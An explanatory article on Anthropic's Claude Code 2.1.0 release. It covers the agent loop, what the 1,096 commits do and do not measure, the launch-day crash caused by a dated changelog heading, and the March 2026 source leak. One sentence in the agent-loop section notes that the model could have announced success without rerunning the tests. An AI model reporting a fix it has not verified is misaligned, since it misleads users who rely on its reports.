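# Claude Code 2.1.0: Anthropic's release of January 2026

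## What Claude Code was at the start of 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic is the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. A coding agent is a program that lets an AI model work on software directly. A chatbot can write code, but the user has to copy it into the right file, run it and report any error message. A coding agent does these steps itself, often on the user's computer. A software developer's review of the year in language models, *2025* (Willison, 2025), describes coding agents as systems that write code, execute it, inspect the results and then try again.

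Anthropic released version 2.1.0 on 7 January 2026. The previous version, 2.0.76, offered Claude Opus 4.5 as its best model, which was then six weeks old. In December 2026 the version numbers still begin with 2.1, and Claude Code runs in the terminal (the window where programmers type commands), code editors, a desktop app, the browser and Slack. Its models are now several generations newer. Anthropic (2026) added Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, which can process a million word-sized pieces of text at once, five times as many as Opus 4.5.

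### The agent loop

The model is the trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program on its own. The harness is the software around the model that does these things. Strictly speaking, Claude Code is a harness. Anthropic's documentation describes it as the layer that provides the tools and manages the information the model works from. When a task requires an action, the model produces a request in a fixed format, called a tool call, and the harness carries it out.

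Anthropic's developer guide walks through an example in which a user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in the file auth.ts. A test is a short program that checks whether other code works as it should. The harness sends the model this request, along with the standing instructions, a description of each tool and the conversation so far. The model responds with a tool call to run the project's test command.

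The harness checks permission before running a tool call. Depending on the user's settings, it allows the call, refuses it or asks the user. Willison noted that at the end of 2025 most coding agents asked before almost every action, which he thought sensible when one mistake could wipe a user's home folder. If the user agrees, the harness runs the command. In this case three tests fail, and the output goes back to the model as part of the conversation. On the second pass the model requests two files, the code and its tests. On the third it edits the code and requests the test command again, and all three tests pass. On the fourth it reports that the bug is fixed and makes no further tool call, so the loop ends.

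If the user refuses a tool call, the harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of the call. The model then typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot continue.

The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, unless the user interrupts it first or it reaches a cap the user has set on turns or spending. In this example, the second test run gives the model good reason to stop, but the loop would also have ended if the model had skipped that run and announced success right after the edit.

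Models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words, and the context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Opus 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens, according to *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025). Instructions, tool descriptions, file contents and command output accumulate in the window from one pass to the next, and one big file can take up thousands of tokens. Near the limit, the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which may leave out early instructions. Anthropic therefore tells users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a text file that the harness includes with every request.

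A session is one continuing conversation with Claude Code. Claude Code saves it on the user's computer, so the user can close it and resume it later. A new session starts with none of the old conversation in its context window.

Claude Code 2.1.0 changed the harness but not the model, so judging it requires some sense of how much each contributes to an agent's ability. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) argues that the scores reported for models on agent tests actually measure the model and harness together. It cites SWE-agent, a research harness whose developers substantially raised accuracy on a standard coding test by redesigning the tools while keeping the model fixed. That result is hard to reconcile with the sceptical view, which Gu also discusses, that most harnesses amount to the same loop once the model is fixed. However, it concerns the basic design of a harness,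 not late refinements to a mature product.

### What a user could add

By January 2026, users could customize the harness considerably without editing its code. A permission rule is a pattern that determines whether the harness allows matching tool calls, refuses them or asks the user. For example, a user can permanently allow the test command instead of approving it each time. A hook is an action that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point, such as a script that inspects each command before it runs and can block it.

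A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task. The model reads the main file, SKILL.md, when a task calls for it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) uses a skill for PDF documents as its example. Claude could already understand PDFs but had trouble filling in forms. The skill explains how to do this and includes a script that lists a form's fields, because ordinary code gives the same answer every time, which a model may not do.

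A slash command is a saved prompt or function that the user runs by typing a slash and its name. A sub-agent is a second agent that the main agent starts to do part of a job. It works in its own context window and sends back a summary, so it can read forty files to find one function and add only a paragraph to the main conversation. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent access to outside tools or data, such as a company's database, through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for such connections.

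Plugins are packages of these additions. Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins* describes a plugin as any combination of slash commands, sub-agents, MCP servers and hooks that a user can install with a single command. A team could use one to give every member the same checks on new code. Anyone could also publish a catalogue of plugins for others to install, and one engineer, Seth Hobson, already offered a collection of more than 80 specialised sub-agents.

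### From side project to version 2.0.76

Boris Cherny, later the head of Claude Code, started it as a side project while working in an experimental division of Anthropic. Engineers across the company adopted it so readily that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, asked Cherny whether he was forcing them to use it. Cherny recounted this in Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026).

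Anthropic first released Claude Code to the public in February 2025, as a limited research preview. (An article in Fortune (2026) says February 2024, which is a year too early.) *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* announced it after the new model. The preview could already search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, and send changes to GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code. Anthropic wrote that in early testing Claude Code had finished tasks in a single pass that normally took 45 minutes or more by hand, but did not say how many tasks there were or how often it failed. The company also wanted to learn from the preview how developers work with Claude, and to use that to improve later models. At the end of the year, Willison called the launch the most impactful event of 2025 in his field.

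Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May 2025, alongside the Claude 4 models. It also added extensions that showed proposed edits inside VS Code and JetBrains code editors, and a kit for building other agents on the same core.

In October, Anthropic released plugins in public beta, as AlternativeTo's *Anthropic launches unified plugin support for Claude Code in public beta* (2025) reported that month. It also released a web version in October, which let a user assign a task and come back later to a proposed change. The web version ran remotely, so it could work without constant approvals and without risk to the user's computer. Anthropic released skills on 16 October and published their format as an open standard on 18 December, which let other companies' agents use the same skill folders.

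Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025. It cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a third of what Anthropic had charged for Opus 4 in May. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reported that on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real faults from software projects, the model at a medium setting matched the best score of the smaller Sonnet 4.5 with 76% fewer output tokens. At its highest setting, it scored 4.3 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.5 with 48% fewer output tokens. On release day, Anthropic also added Claude Code to its desktop app and removed the special caps on Opus, so subscribers could use it as their everyday model.

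On 2 December Anthropic announced that it was buying Bun, the software that runs Claude Code on users' machines. The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Bun in-house, the runtime powering Claude Code’s $1B ARR* put the number of those users in the millions. Anthropic also disclosed in the announcement that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue in November, six months after general release. Run-rate revenue is the current month's revenue multiplied by twelve, as Willison (2025) explains in *Anthropic acquires Bun*. Claude Code was therefore bringing in over $80 million a month, but had not yet earned a billion dollars in total. Anthropic's total revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October, which would make Claude Code's share about a seventh.

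### The new-year surge

The mood changed quickly over the holidays. On 4 January 2026, three days before version 2.1.0, Willison (2026) wrote that the latest models felt like an "inflection point", where a small improvement had suddenly made many harder coding problems solvable. He gave a fuller account in May in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026). According to that account, Anthropic and OpenAI had spent most of 2025 training their models on coding problems whose answers a computer can check, and in November the agents went from often working to mostly working. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy dated the change to December, writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December" in a passage that Willison (2026) reposted.

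The Christmas break explains the gap between the two dates. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) points out that it gave people who were normally too busy a couple of weeks to try the new models. He credits the combination of Opus 4.5 and the Claude Code harness, not the model alone.

Much of the evidence for the surge is testimony from enthusiastic users rather than measurement. VentureBeat collected posts from X in which developers described an addiction to Claude Code and a lawyer with no programming background called it amazing. Later in January, Fortune reported that people who could not program were using it to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. It also repeated a senior Google engineer's anecdote that the tool had recreated a year's work in an hour.

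Some measurements supported the excitement. Willison reproduced a chart by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It estimates the length of software tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The best models of 2024 stayed under 30 minutes; Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours. These results come from a set of test tasks and don't measure how much useful work people got done over Christmas. Willison's own experience was mixed. His projects included a slow and buggy JavaScript interpreter that he says nobody needed, and he has since quietly retired quite a few projects from that season. *Claude Codes #3*, a newsletter Zvi published in the second half of January, quotes users who had spent an hour or a weekend adjusting their Claude Code settings with little else to show for it, and warns readers to keep an actual task in mind.

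The same newsletter describes usage rising faster than Anthropic could add servers. Large companies had signed up well before the holidays, and in December Anthropic named Netflix, Spotify, KPMG, L'Oréal and Salesforce among its customers.

### Who could use it, and at what price

In January 2026, subscribers to certain paid Claude plans could use Claude Code. VentureBeat listed Pro at $20 a month, Max at $100, a premium seat on a Team plan at $150, and Enterprise at varying prices. Max also had a $200 level with a larger usage allowance. Developers could instead pay by the token through Anthropic's API, where Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

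For heavy users, the subscription was much cheaper than paying by the token. At the token rates, $200 would buy eight million output tokens and no input, and an agent resends a growing conversation as input on every pass through its loop. Willison observed that Claude Code could use so many tokens on demanding tasks that $200 a month was a substantial discount. Zvi thought Anthropic was probably losing money on customers who ran their subscriptions through other companies' programs. Anthropic's terms had always forbidden this, and in January it began to enforce them. Customers could still use the same models through those programs, but they had to pay by the token.

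## What the release contained and what 1,096 commits measures

Boris Cherny announced version 2.1.0 on X on 7 January 2026. In a report that the news aggregator Ground News (2026) dates to 8 January, VentureBeat wrote that the post had appeared "last night". Cherny said the release contained 1,096 commits, each a recorded set of changes to the program's source code. Anthropic's changelog, its public list of changes in each version, has 109 entries for 2.1.0. Techzine described the commits as "more than a thousand separate changes", which is about ten times too high if a change means something a user could notice.

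A short blog post, MaK's *Claude Code 2.1.0 Officially Released* (2026), seems to follow Cherny's announcement closely. It shares with VentureBeat an example of a permission rule, `Bash(*-h*)`, that does not appear in the changelog, so both probably took it from Cherny. MaK lists seven highlights:

- Shift+Enter starts a new line without any setup.
- Individual agents and skills can have their own hooks.
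- Skills gain several features, including hot reload.
- Agents keep working after the user refuses a tool call.
- Claude can respond in the user's preferred language.
- Permission rules accept wildcards.
- The command /teleport moves a session to the web.

These highlights correspond to about eleven of the 109 entries, and none of those eleven begins with "Fixed". At least one of the highlights may have been announced before it was available. *【2026/1/8最新アプデ】Claude Code 2.1.0の重要変更点を触ってみた* (2026), a Japanese walkthrough of the release, reports not finding /teleport in the terminal, on the web or in the desktop app.

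### The 109 entries

Judging by their first words, 54 of the entries are fixes, about half of the total. Another 28 are additions and 19 are improvements, and the other eight begin with "Changed", "Removed", "Reduced", "Updated" or "Multiple". Some fixes were serious, such as one that stopped passwords and access keys from ending up in debug logs. Less serious ones dealt with images that vanished from queued messages, pasted text that disappeared when a user recalled an earlier prompt, and extra blank lines in prompts containing Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Others were tiny, such as the removal of a stray colon from a message.

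For the Japanese walkthrough, Claude Code sorted the entries by importance. Its lists contain 53 bug fixes, almost the same as the count by first word, but its summary table below them gives 48.

The first word of an entry is only a rough guide to what the entry contains. Anthropic listed a change to how Claude Code handles an expired login under "Fixed" in version 2.1.4, then listed it under "Updated" in 2.1.6 with the rest of the wording unchanged. Two of the 109 entries for 2.1.0 also appear under neighbouring versions: a Windows display fix under 2.0.74 and a change to a required software library under 2.1.2. Entries also vary in size, from an addition that covers about two dozen keyboard commands to an entry that reads, in full, "Improved /stats output".

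Much of the release makes Claude Code more convenient to use. In many terminals, Enter and Shift+Enter send a program the same signal, so users who wanted Shift+Enter to start a new line had to change their terminal's settings. Since 2.1.0, Shift+Enter has worked without setup in the terminals iTerm2, WezTerm, Ghostty and Kitty.

The language setting determines which language Claude responds in. Japanese users had previously done this with an instruction in CLAUDE.md. Session titles on the resume screen didn't follow the setting until version 2.1.16, about two weeks later.

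The keyboard commands come from Vim, a text editor that people operate with short key sequences instead of menus. Claude Code users can edit their prompts with Vim-style commands, and version 2.1.0 added commands for copying, pasting, indenting and joining lines, among others. For example, typing `yy` and then `3p` copies a line and pastes it three times.

A less visible change affects responses that reach the limit on how many tokens a model can produce at once. Claude Code used to show an error message when this happened, but since 2.1.0 it has had the model continue automatically. This probably matters more than the other small changes to anyone who leaves the agent working alone, because an error can hold up the job until someone reads it.

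Anthropic also removed the approval step for plan mode, in which the model plans before editing anything. A new setting hides the user's email address and organisation, which is useful for screen recordings. Anthropic also changed the word "Interrupted" from red to grey to make it less alarming.

The changelog omits some changes and has no entry for version 2.0.77. In *Claude 2.1.0*, the GitHub user denysvitali (2026) compared the text strings in the program files of 2.0.77 and 2.1.0 on release day. According to this comparison, a feature for asking quick side questions had disappeared, and Anthropic had changed how Claude Code credits Claude in a user's commits. The old version added the credit by amending each commit, while the new one includes it in the command that creates the commit.

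denysvitali also found traces of an automatic search for tools, which Anthropic turned on for all users a week later, in version 2.1.7. Strings show that code is present in a program, not that it is active. Some of the work in 2.1.0 was evidently there for later.

### Why there are ten commits for every entry

Programmers save their work as commits, and a commit can be a one-letter correction or a thousand new lines. A pull request proposes adding one or more commits to the shared code, so that colleagues can review them together. A release is the version that users install, and it may contain hundreds of pull requests. A changelog entry describes a change for users, and it can cover any number of commits.

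The 1,096 commits average just over ten for each of the 109 entries. In the thirty days before 27 December 2025, Cherny completed 259 pull requests containing 497 commits, or about 1.9 commits each. At that rate, 1,096 commits would make about 570 pull requests, or about five per entry. This is a rough conversion because Cherny's habits may not match the team's.

Some of the remaining work would be invisible to users. Developers write tests, reorganise old code and add ways to track how people use the program. They also build features that ship switched off, like the tool search, and abandon others before release. If a new feature breaks and someone fixes it before users see it, the fix needs a commit but no changelog entry.

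Even a small feature like Shift+Enter can create a lot of work. Two fixes in 2.1.0 concern the same four terminals: one restores the keyboard to its normal state when Claude Code closes, and the other repairs the shortcuts for jumping between words. Version 2.1.6 fixed the number pad and another way of starting a new line in terminals that use a newer method of reporting key presses. Version 2.1.9 fixed the shortcut for suspending the program in the original four terminals. The changelog doesn't connect these entries, but they look like side effects of one change. If so, one highlight in Cherny's announcement accounts for six entries across three versions, and probably many more commits.

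VentureBeat, Techzine and MaK do not give the period that the 1,096 commits cover, so the ratio of ten commits per entry is uncertain. If Cherny counted from version 2.0.76, the 109 entries are the right comparison. If he counted from the start of the 2.0 series, the same commits also produced the entries of dozens of earlier versions, and the ratio is far too high. Cherny alone would have needed a little over two months to make 1,096 commits at his December pace.

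Outsiders have no obvious way to check the figure or what Cherny counted to reach it. Anthropic's public GitHub repository has the changelog, a tag for each release and numbered bug reports from users, which Anthropic (2026) cites in many later entries, but Anthropic does not appear to develop the program there. denysvitali worked from strings in the finished files, a laborious method that would make little sense if the source code were available. The figure therefore rests on Cherny's word, though it is plausible given his own output.

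### Who wrote the code

In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, Cherny said his 497 commits in December added 40,000 lines of code and removed 38,000. "Every single line was written by Claude Code + Opus 4.5," he wrote. He said that a year earlier, Claude had struggled to write shell commands correctly and could work for only seconds or minutes at a time.

The statement covers only one person's contributions, and the period it covers ends eleven days before the release, although much of that work presumably went into 2.1.0 or the versions just before it. Cherny made a broader claim in a May 2026 podcast interview, summarised in *Anthropic Claude Code负责人* (2026) on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. He said that Claude Code by then wrote 100% of its own code, while people still decided the direction of the product. He also said that he no longer wrote code himself and had one Claude writing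 prompts for others.

A model can write all of a program's code while a person decides what the code should do. In a February comment that Willison also reposted, Cherny said Anthropic was still hiring engineers because someone had to prompt the Claudes, talk to customers and decide what to build next. His December figures do not show how much he specified in advance or how many attempts he threw away.

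A trial in the summer of 2026 gives a better idea of the second quantity. For several weeks, Cherny had Claude do routine maintenance on Anthropic's apps, including the terminal version of Claude Code. Claude worked on a schedule, without anyone assigning each task. According to 新智元's *388个PR全部AI操刀，180个已合并！Claude之父：程序员只剩下签字* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, Claude opened 388 pull requests and Anthropic merged 180 of them, or 46%. Some of the others may still have been waiting for review rather than rejected.

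Claude had eleven maintenance jobs, none of which was to build something new. In one, it opened an app in a simulator and pressed things until the app crashed, then looked for the cause and proposed a fix. In another, it removed unused code. If it wasn't sure that a piece of code was unused, it added a log entry, waited a day, and deleted the code if nothing had run it.

Someone still has to decide whether to merge each proposal. According to 新智元, Anthropic announced in March 2026 that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that review had become the bottleneck.

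### Do many commits mean much progress?

MaK takes the 1,096 commits as a sign of rapid iteration and calls 2.1.0 one of the most substantial updates to Claude Code so far. That may be true, but getting there from the number of commits takes four premises:

- Cherny's figure is correct, and the commits went into 2.1.0.
- A commit represents a roughly constant amount of work.
- The work reached users.
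- What reached users made Claude Code better.

Cherny was in a position to know the figure, so the main doubt about the first premise is the missing period.

The assumption that every commit represents the same amount of work is much weaker. It was never very reliable, because some programmers commit every small step and others commit once a day. It is even less reliable when a model writes the code, because an extra commit then takes very little human effort. In Cherny's summer trial, the number of pull requests must have depended partly on how often he scheduled the jobs. A commit count from January 2026 is therefore hard to compare with one from a team that wrote its code by hand.

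It seems right that users don't care how long a fix took, since a repaired crash is just as useful if a model repaired it in five minutes. But a defender of the commit count who argues this is treating the repaired crash as the evidence of progress, and the number of commits adds almost nothing to that evidence.

In the May interview, Cherny said that code per engineer had grown by about 250% with no decline in quality or stability. The claim is weaker because 虎嗅网 does not report how Anthropic measured quality, and because Cherny is the head of Claude Code.

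The line counts are just as ambiguous. Cherny's 40,000 added and 38,000 removed lines leave a net gain of only 2,000. Claude could have spent the month rewriting its own code. It could also have been removing code that wasn't needed, which can be some of the most valuable work on a large program because every remaining line has to be maintained. One would have to read the changes to know which.

It is easier to judge, at least in part, whether the work reached users, because the 109 entries are public and users could try most of the features the same day. Reorganising the code may benefit users later by making the next feature quicker to build, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of the 1,096 commits did this.

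The changes were not necessarily improvements. Half of the entries are fixes, and a fix sometimes only undoes recent damage. On 14 January, version 2.1.7 corrected the calculation of how full the context window could get before Claude Code blocked further input. On 20 January, version 2.1.14 fixed a regression (a fault introduced by an earlier change) that had blocked users when the window was about 65% full instead of the intended 98% or so. The first correction probably caused the regression. The changelog lists both changes as fixes, although the program may have been worse for several days between them.

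Reading all 54 fixes in 2.1.0 this way would be unfair. A product with millions of users gets many fault reports, and a long list of fixes is partly a sign of good maintenance. Many of these fixes dealt with mere nuisances, like the vanishing images. The entries are much better evidence of progress than the commits when read individually rather than counted. But they describe Anthropic's changes to the harness, and a more convenient harness doesn't necessarily make an agent write better code.

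### What the step to 2.1 signalled

Many developers number their software by a convention called semantic versioning. They raise the first number for changes that break existing features, the middle number for new features that don't, and the last number for fixes. By this convention, going from 2.0.76 to 2.1.0 would signal new features and no breakage. denysvitali calls it a "minor version bump", the usual term for raising the middle number and not necessarily a judgment of what the release contained.

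Anthropic does not follow the convention strictly, however. Both before and after 2.1.0, it added features in releases that changed only the last number. Version 2.0.72 let Claude control the Chrome browser, and 2.0.74 gave it a tool for finding where a piece of code is defined. Version 2.1.3 merged slash commands with skills, and 2.1.32 added Claude Opus 4.6 and an experimental feature for teams of agents.

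The size of a release doesn't explain the numbering either. The six versions released from 9 to 14 January had 78 entries together, nearly three-quarters as many as 2.1.0. Version 2.1.69, released in March, had more than 100 changes, according to *Claude Code v2.1.69* (2026) on the unofficial site ClaudeWorld, which calls it the largest release in the 2.1 series. Version 2.1.12 had one entry, for a display bug.

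The step to 2.1 therefore looks partly like a decision about presentation. Anthropic had many features ready in the first full week of the year, when interest in Claude Code was high and people on X were already discussing the update. The new number may also have had a practical purpose, because several of the additions are settings for skill and agent files, and people who share files with those settings can simply tell others that they need "2.1 or later".

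Anthropic has not raised the middle number since 2.1.0. Version 2.1.337 came out on 4 December 2026, according to oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.337* (2026), a Japanese news page that checked the date against the tag on GitHub. The last number rose by about one a day on average over those eleven months. In one working week in April, it went from 92 to 101 (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *Changelog* has no entry for some versions, including 2.1.1, 2.1.8 and 2.1.13. Version 2.1.1 was out by 8 January, a day after a fault stopped 2.1.0 from starting. Some entries are long, such as the one for version 2.1.251, from August, which lists at least 64 items. By November, Anthropic was grouping the changes in longer releases by type and hiding long lists of fixes until the reader opened them.

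Version 2.1.337 was a smaller release with a similar mixture of changes. It let users install a plugin by pasting the address of its code repository, and it added a symbol to the start of many warnings to distinguish them from Claude's replies. It also fixed a bug from 2.1.333 that stopped Claude Code from starting if the user launched it with an outdated tool name.

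## Why Claude Code stopped starting on launch day

On 7 January 2026, shortly after the release of version 2.1.0, Claude Code stopped starting and showed the error message `Invalid Version: 2.1.0 (2026-01-07)`. The text after the colon was the newest heading in the changelog. Earlier headings, such as 2.0.76, contained only a version number, but this one also contained the release date, and Claude Code tried to read the whole heading as a version number.

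Claude Code reads its changelog only to show users a few lines about what is new. Most of what went wrong can be worked out from two sources. The first is *Claude Code CLI was broken*, a Hacker News discussion that sneilan1 started on launch day, in which another user pasted an unofficial fix that names the three functions at fault. The second is *source dump of claude code*, an unofficial copy of the source code that Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026, which includes the file that handles the changelog. That code dates from more than two months after the failure, but two of its functions closely match two in the fix.

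The failure probably went like this:

1. An automated account on GitHub added the heading with the date to Anthropic's public changelog.
2. Claude Code, running on users' computers, downloaded the changelog and saved a copy.
3. The next time it started, it split the saved file into entries at each line beginning with `##`, which marks a heading in Markdown, a simple format for text documents. It took each heading to be a version number.
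4. It compared the version numbers in order to sort the entries by age.
5. The comparison produced an error when it reached the heading with the date. Nothing in the program dealt with that error, so the program stopped.

Anthropic could include the changelog with each version, but Claude Code instead downloads it in the background and shows the news at the next start. According to a comment in the March code, it does this because the software that draws its screen makes it hard to change text already there.

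### What counts as a version number

Computers compare text one character at a time, so sorting the headings as text would put 2.0.9 after 2.0.76. Claude Code therefore had to break each version into separate numbers first, using a library (ready-made code) that follows semantic versioning.

Semantic versioning gives each of a version's three whole numbers a meaning and requires full stops between them. A developer can add a hyphen and a label to mark a test version that precedes the real release, or a plus sign and a note about how or when the program was built. These additions can contain only letters, digits, hyphens and full stops, so a space or a bracket makes the whole version invalid.

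| Text | How the library reads it |
|---|---|
| `2.1.0` | Version 2.1.0 |
| `2.1.0-20260107` | A test version that comes before 2.1.0 |
| `2.1.0+20260107` | Version 2.1.0, with a note that does not affect sorting |
| `2.1.0 (2026-01-07)` | Not a version |

So the same date would have been harmless after a plus sign. Claude Code used the library's lenient mode, which accepts small errors such as a missing hyphen, but not a space and a bracket. One invalid heading was enough to stop the program, because sorting a list compares every item with at least one other.

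The unofficial patch changed four places in the installed program so that each heading passed through a function that extracts the first thing resembling a version number, which turns `2.1.0 (2026-01-07)` into 2.1.0. Users also shared a simpler workaround, which was to replace the saved changelog with a file containing only the title "Changelog". This left Claude Code with no version headings to compare, and making the file read-only prevented the program from overwriting it.

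### Which versions failed

The invalid text came from the changelog, which older versions of Claude Code also downloaded, so people still on the 2.0 series found that the program would not start either. The number 2.1.0 is a valid version number, although the error message and the bug reports made it look faulty. AI Insight Log, in *Claude Code 2.1.1 Recovers After Changelog Crash with Hot‑Reloaded Skills*, quotes the error from one of those reports as "[BUG] Invalid Version: 2.1.0", without the date.

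Some older copies may have kept working. In the March code, Claude Code downloads the changelog only if its version has changed since the last start or if it has no saved copy. If it already worked this way in January, someone who had been using 2.0.76 for a while would have kept an old, harmless changelog. The failures on older versions would then have affected people who had just installed or updated to one. But the January code may have downloaded the file more often.

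A company that kept its programmers on 2.0.76 as a precaution could still have received the bad changelog, because Anthropic sent it out separately from its updates.

### How Anthropic repaired it

Anthropic removed the date from the heading about two hours after the first bug reports, in pull request 16686, which changed only the changelog. A commenter in sneilan1's thread complained that the pull request was titled just "Update CHANGELOG.md" and had a blank description, with no explanation of why the edit was necessary.

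Some users may have needed longer to recover. The March code reads the saved changelog before a new download can finish, so if a computer had already stored the bad heading, Claude Code could have kept failing until the user deleted the file. No source gives a count of such cases.

AI Insight Log is probably wrong that Anthropic withdrew 2.1.0 and moved the program back to 2.0.76. The page gives no source for the rollback, and it is unreliable on the release in general, since it presents hot reloading and most of the other highlights of 2.1.0 as new in 2.1.1. More importantly, a rollback would not have solved the problem if 2.0.76 could fail on the same file.

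Anthropic rolls back versions when the program itself is at fault. In April 2026, version 2.1.120 crashed when users resumed an earlier session. In an incident notice reproduced in IsDown's *Claude Code v2.1.120 Crashes on Startup* (2026), Anthropic announced that automatic updates would return affected users to 2.1.119 and gave a command to revert manually. It closed the incident in under an hour. The January sources contain no comparable notice.

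Another problem on 7 January makes the failure look longer than it was. IsDown's *Claude subscription usage limits not visible in Claude.ai and Claude Code* (2026) records an incident of about ten hours. In the forum discussion, denysvitali said that the limits had disappeared altogether and that he had run 40 agents at once for two hours on the $20 plan. A changelog heading would not explain missing limits on the Claude website, and nobody has shown that the two problems had a common cause.

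Version 2.1.1 was out by the next day, but it has no changelog entry, so what it changed is unknown. The Japanese walkthrough treats 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 as a single update with 109 changes, which suggests that 2.1.1 added no features. It may have fixed the code that reads the changelog, but Anthropic announced no such fix, and its changelog lists none under versions 2.1.2 to 2.1.39.

By March, at least part of the program could handle a bad heading without crashing. The code in *source dump of claude code* accepts a date after a dash, as in `2.1.0 - 2026-01-07`. It would still misread a date in brackets, but if the comparison then produced an error, Claude Code would record it, show no news and start as usual. This does not quite prove that Anthropic fixed the fault, because the home-made repair changed three functions and the third has no counterpart in this file. That third function may have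 caused the January crash while the other two were already safe.

Anthropic has at least avoided repeating the trigger. The heading for 2.1.0 no longer has a date, and the changelog on Anthropic's documentation site keeps each date in a separate field from the version number.

### Is AI-written code to blame?

The crash came less than two weeks after Cherny said that Claude wrote all of his recent code, and many people in sneilan1's thread connected the two. They argued, roughly, that a company that lets AI produce code very quickly ends up with code nobody has thought through. The details of the failure seem to fit, since Claude Code relied on the exact format of a document written for people and let a fault in an optional news feature stop everything else. One commenter called this the kind of choice a language model would make. Another thought that any testing at all would have caught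 the error.

But no public evidence shows that Claude wrote the code that failed. The code that reads the changelog may be older than the month Cherny described, or someone else may have written it. Human programmers have long made the same mistake, writing programs that read loosely formatted text and break when someone changes the format.

It is unclear from public evidence whether a person or a language model added the date. The automated account added entries for three versions at once, and only the newest had a date. One commenter noticed that the account sometimes rewrites old entries or moves them between versions, which simple automation would not do, and suspected human error. Another replied that such random edits are typical of a language model maintaining a document.

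A commenter called solumunus went further and argued that the use of AI is irrelevant, because the developer decides what to test and would have had the right test if they had thought of it, whoever typed the code. That seems right about responsibility, but it seems to overlook a way AI could cause failures. If AI lets one developer produce several times as much code, each part may get less of that developer's attention. Failures could then become more common even if no line is worse than a person would have written.

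Testing before the release might not have caught the error. A commenter called viraptor was surprised that Anthropic did not automatically run the obvious test, which is to start the new version before releasing it. Another, eterm, pointed out that this test might well have passed, because the public changelog changed only after the release and 2.1.0 could read the old headings. Viraptor accepted the explanation.

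The March code strengthens eterm's point. Companies usually run automatic tests on a clean machine, where Claude Code would have no saved changelog. It would start normally, download the changelog in the background and fail only at the second start, so a test that started it once could have passed even with the bad heading already online. The March code also skips the download when Claude Code runs without a person at the keyboard, as it would in many tests.

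Anthropic's employees might not have noticed either. In the March code, builds marked "ant", apparently the company's internal ones, carry their own list of changes instead of using the public changelog. If the January program worked the same way, the people most likely to try a new version early were using builds that did not read the public file.

Still, this excuses only the lack of a start-up test. Anthropic could have tested the program with a damaged changelog, or checked that every heading was a valid version number before publishing the file. Either check would have taken little work, especially since Anthropic had a coding agent that could write it. But someone would first have had to realize that release notes could stop the program. The failure is stronger evidence about how Anthropic checked its releases than about who wrote the code.

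One crash cannot show whether AI-written software is less reliable in general, so it makes sense to look for a pattern. A commenter called omnicognate quoted a reply to an older bug report, which said Claude Code was unlikely to be completely free of a certain error because problems with simultaneous operations are so tricky. He thought a better design would have prevented the error from returning in so many forms. The changelog gives this some support. Versions 2.1.0, 2.1.7 and 2.1.9, released less than two weeks apart, all fixed errors in which a tool call's result had lost its connection to the request.

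*Claude Code Release Pulse* (AR, 2026) sorted 5,132 changelog entries from 385 versions by their first word. In July 2025, 41% of the entries began with "Added". By the middle of 2026 that share had dropped to between 6% and 10%, while "Fixed" had made up at least 56% of entries in every month since February. This could mean that Anthropic spends most of its effort repairing hurried work. As with the 54 fixes in 2.1.0, it may also partly reflect good maintenance, and a team that lets AI make small repairs may fix things it would once have ignored. The changelog does not show which explanation is right, because it does not record how often users ran into faults.

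Solumunus countered that Claude Code was popular and had worked mostly smoothly for him for eight months. This shows that AI-written software can be useful enough for people to put up with its faults. Another user in the same discussion was frustrated by how often things broke, although he agreed that Anthropic usually fixed them quickly.

### The source code published in March

Anthropic made a more lasting release error at the end of March, when it shipped version 2.1.88 with a file that let anyone obtain Claude Code's source code. The article *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March, and Anthropic confirmed the error on 31 March.

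The version appeared on npm, a public registry where programmers download software. Since version 2.1.15, in January, Claude Code had shown people who installed it from npm a notice to switch to another installation method, but Anthropic still published it there. Companies that keep their source code private usually use a tool to compress it and replace meaningful names with short, meaningless ones, which is why the functions in the January repair had names like `W37`. A source map file connects the compressed code to the original so that the company's own programmers can find faults, but it should not have been in the public package.

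Chaofan Shou found the source map and posted about it on X. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the complete source on Anthropic's cloud storage. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site unrelated to the forum, reported that the source contained nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic withdrew the version, but *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub.

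Anthropic told reporters that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved. In a statement to Fortune (2026), it called the event "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It promised measures to prevent a repeat but did not describe the error or say whether AI had written the packaging script. Someone may have changed a setting or forgotten to exclude a file. Whether or not a person made the mistake, no safeguard kept half a million lines of private code out of a routine update.

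The January and March releases both lacked an automatic check just before publication. The January error was in a text file and the March error was in a debugging file. Both files went out alongside the program, and tests of Claude Code's features would not have covered them. An automatic check could have caught the January error by reading the text file's headings, and the March error by listing the package's contents.

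In January, users lost Claude Code for about two hours, and Anthropic could fix the problem by editing one line because every installation read the same file. In March, the program kept working and the loss was Anthropic's, but the company could not recall the copies.

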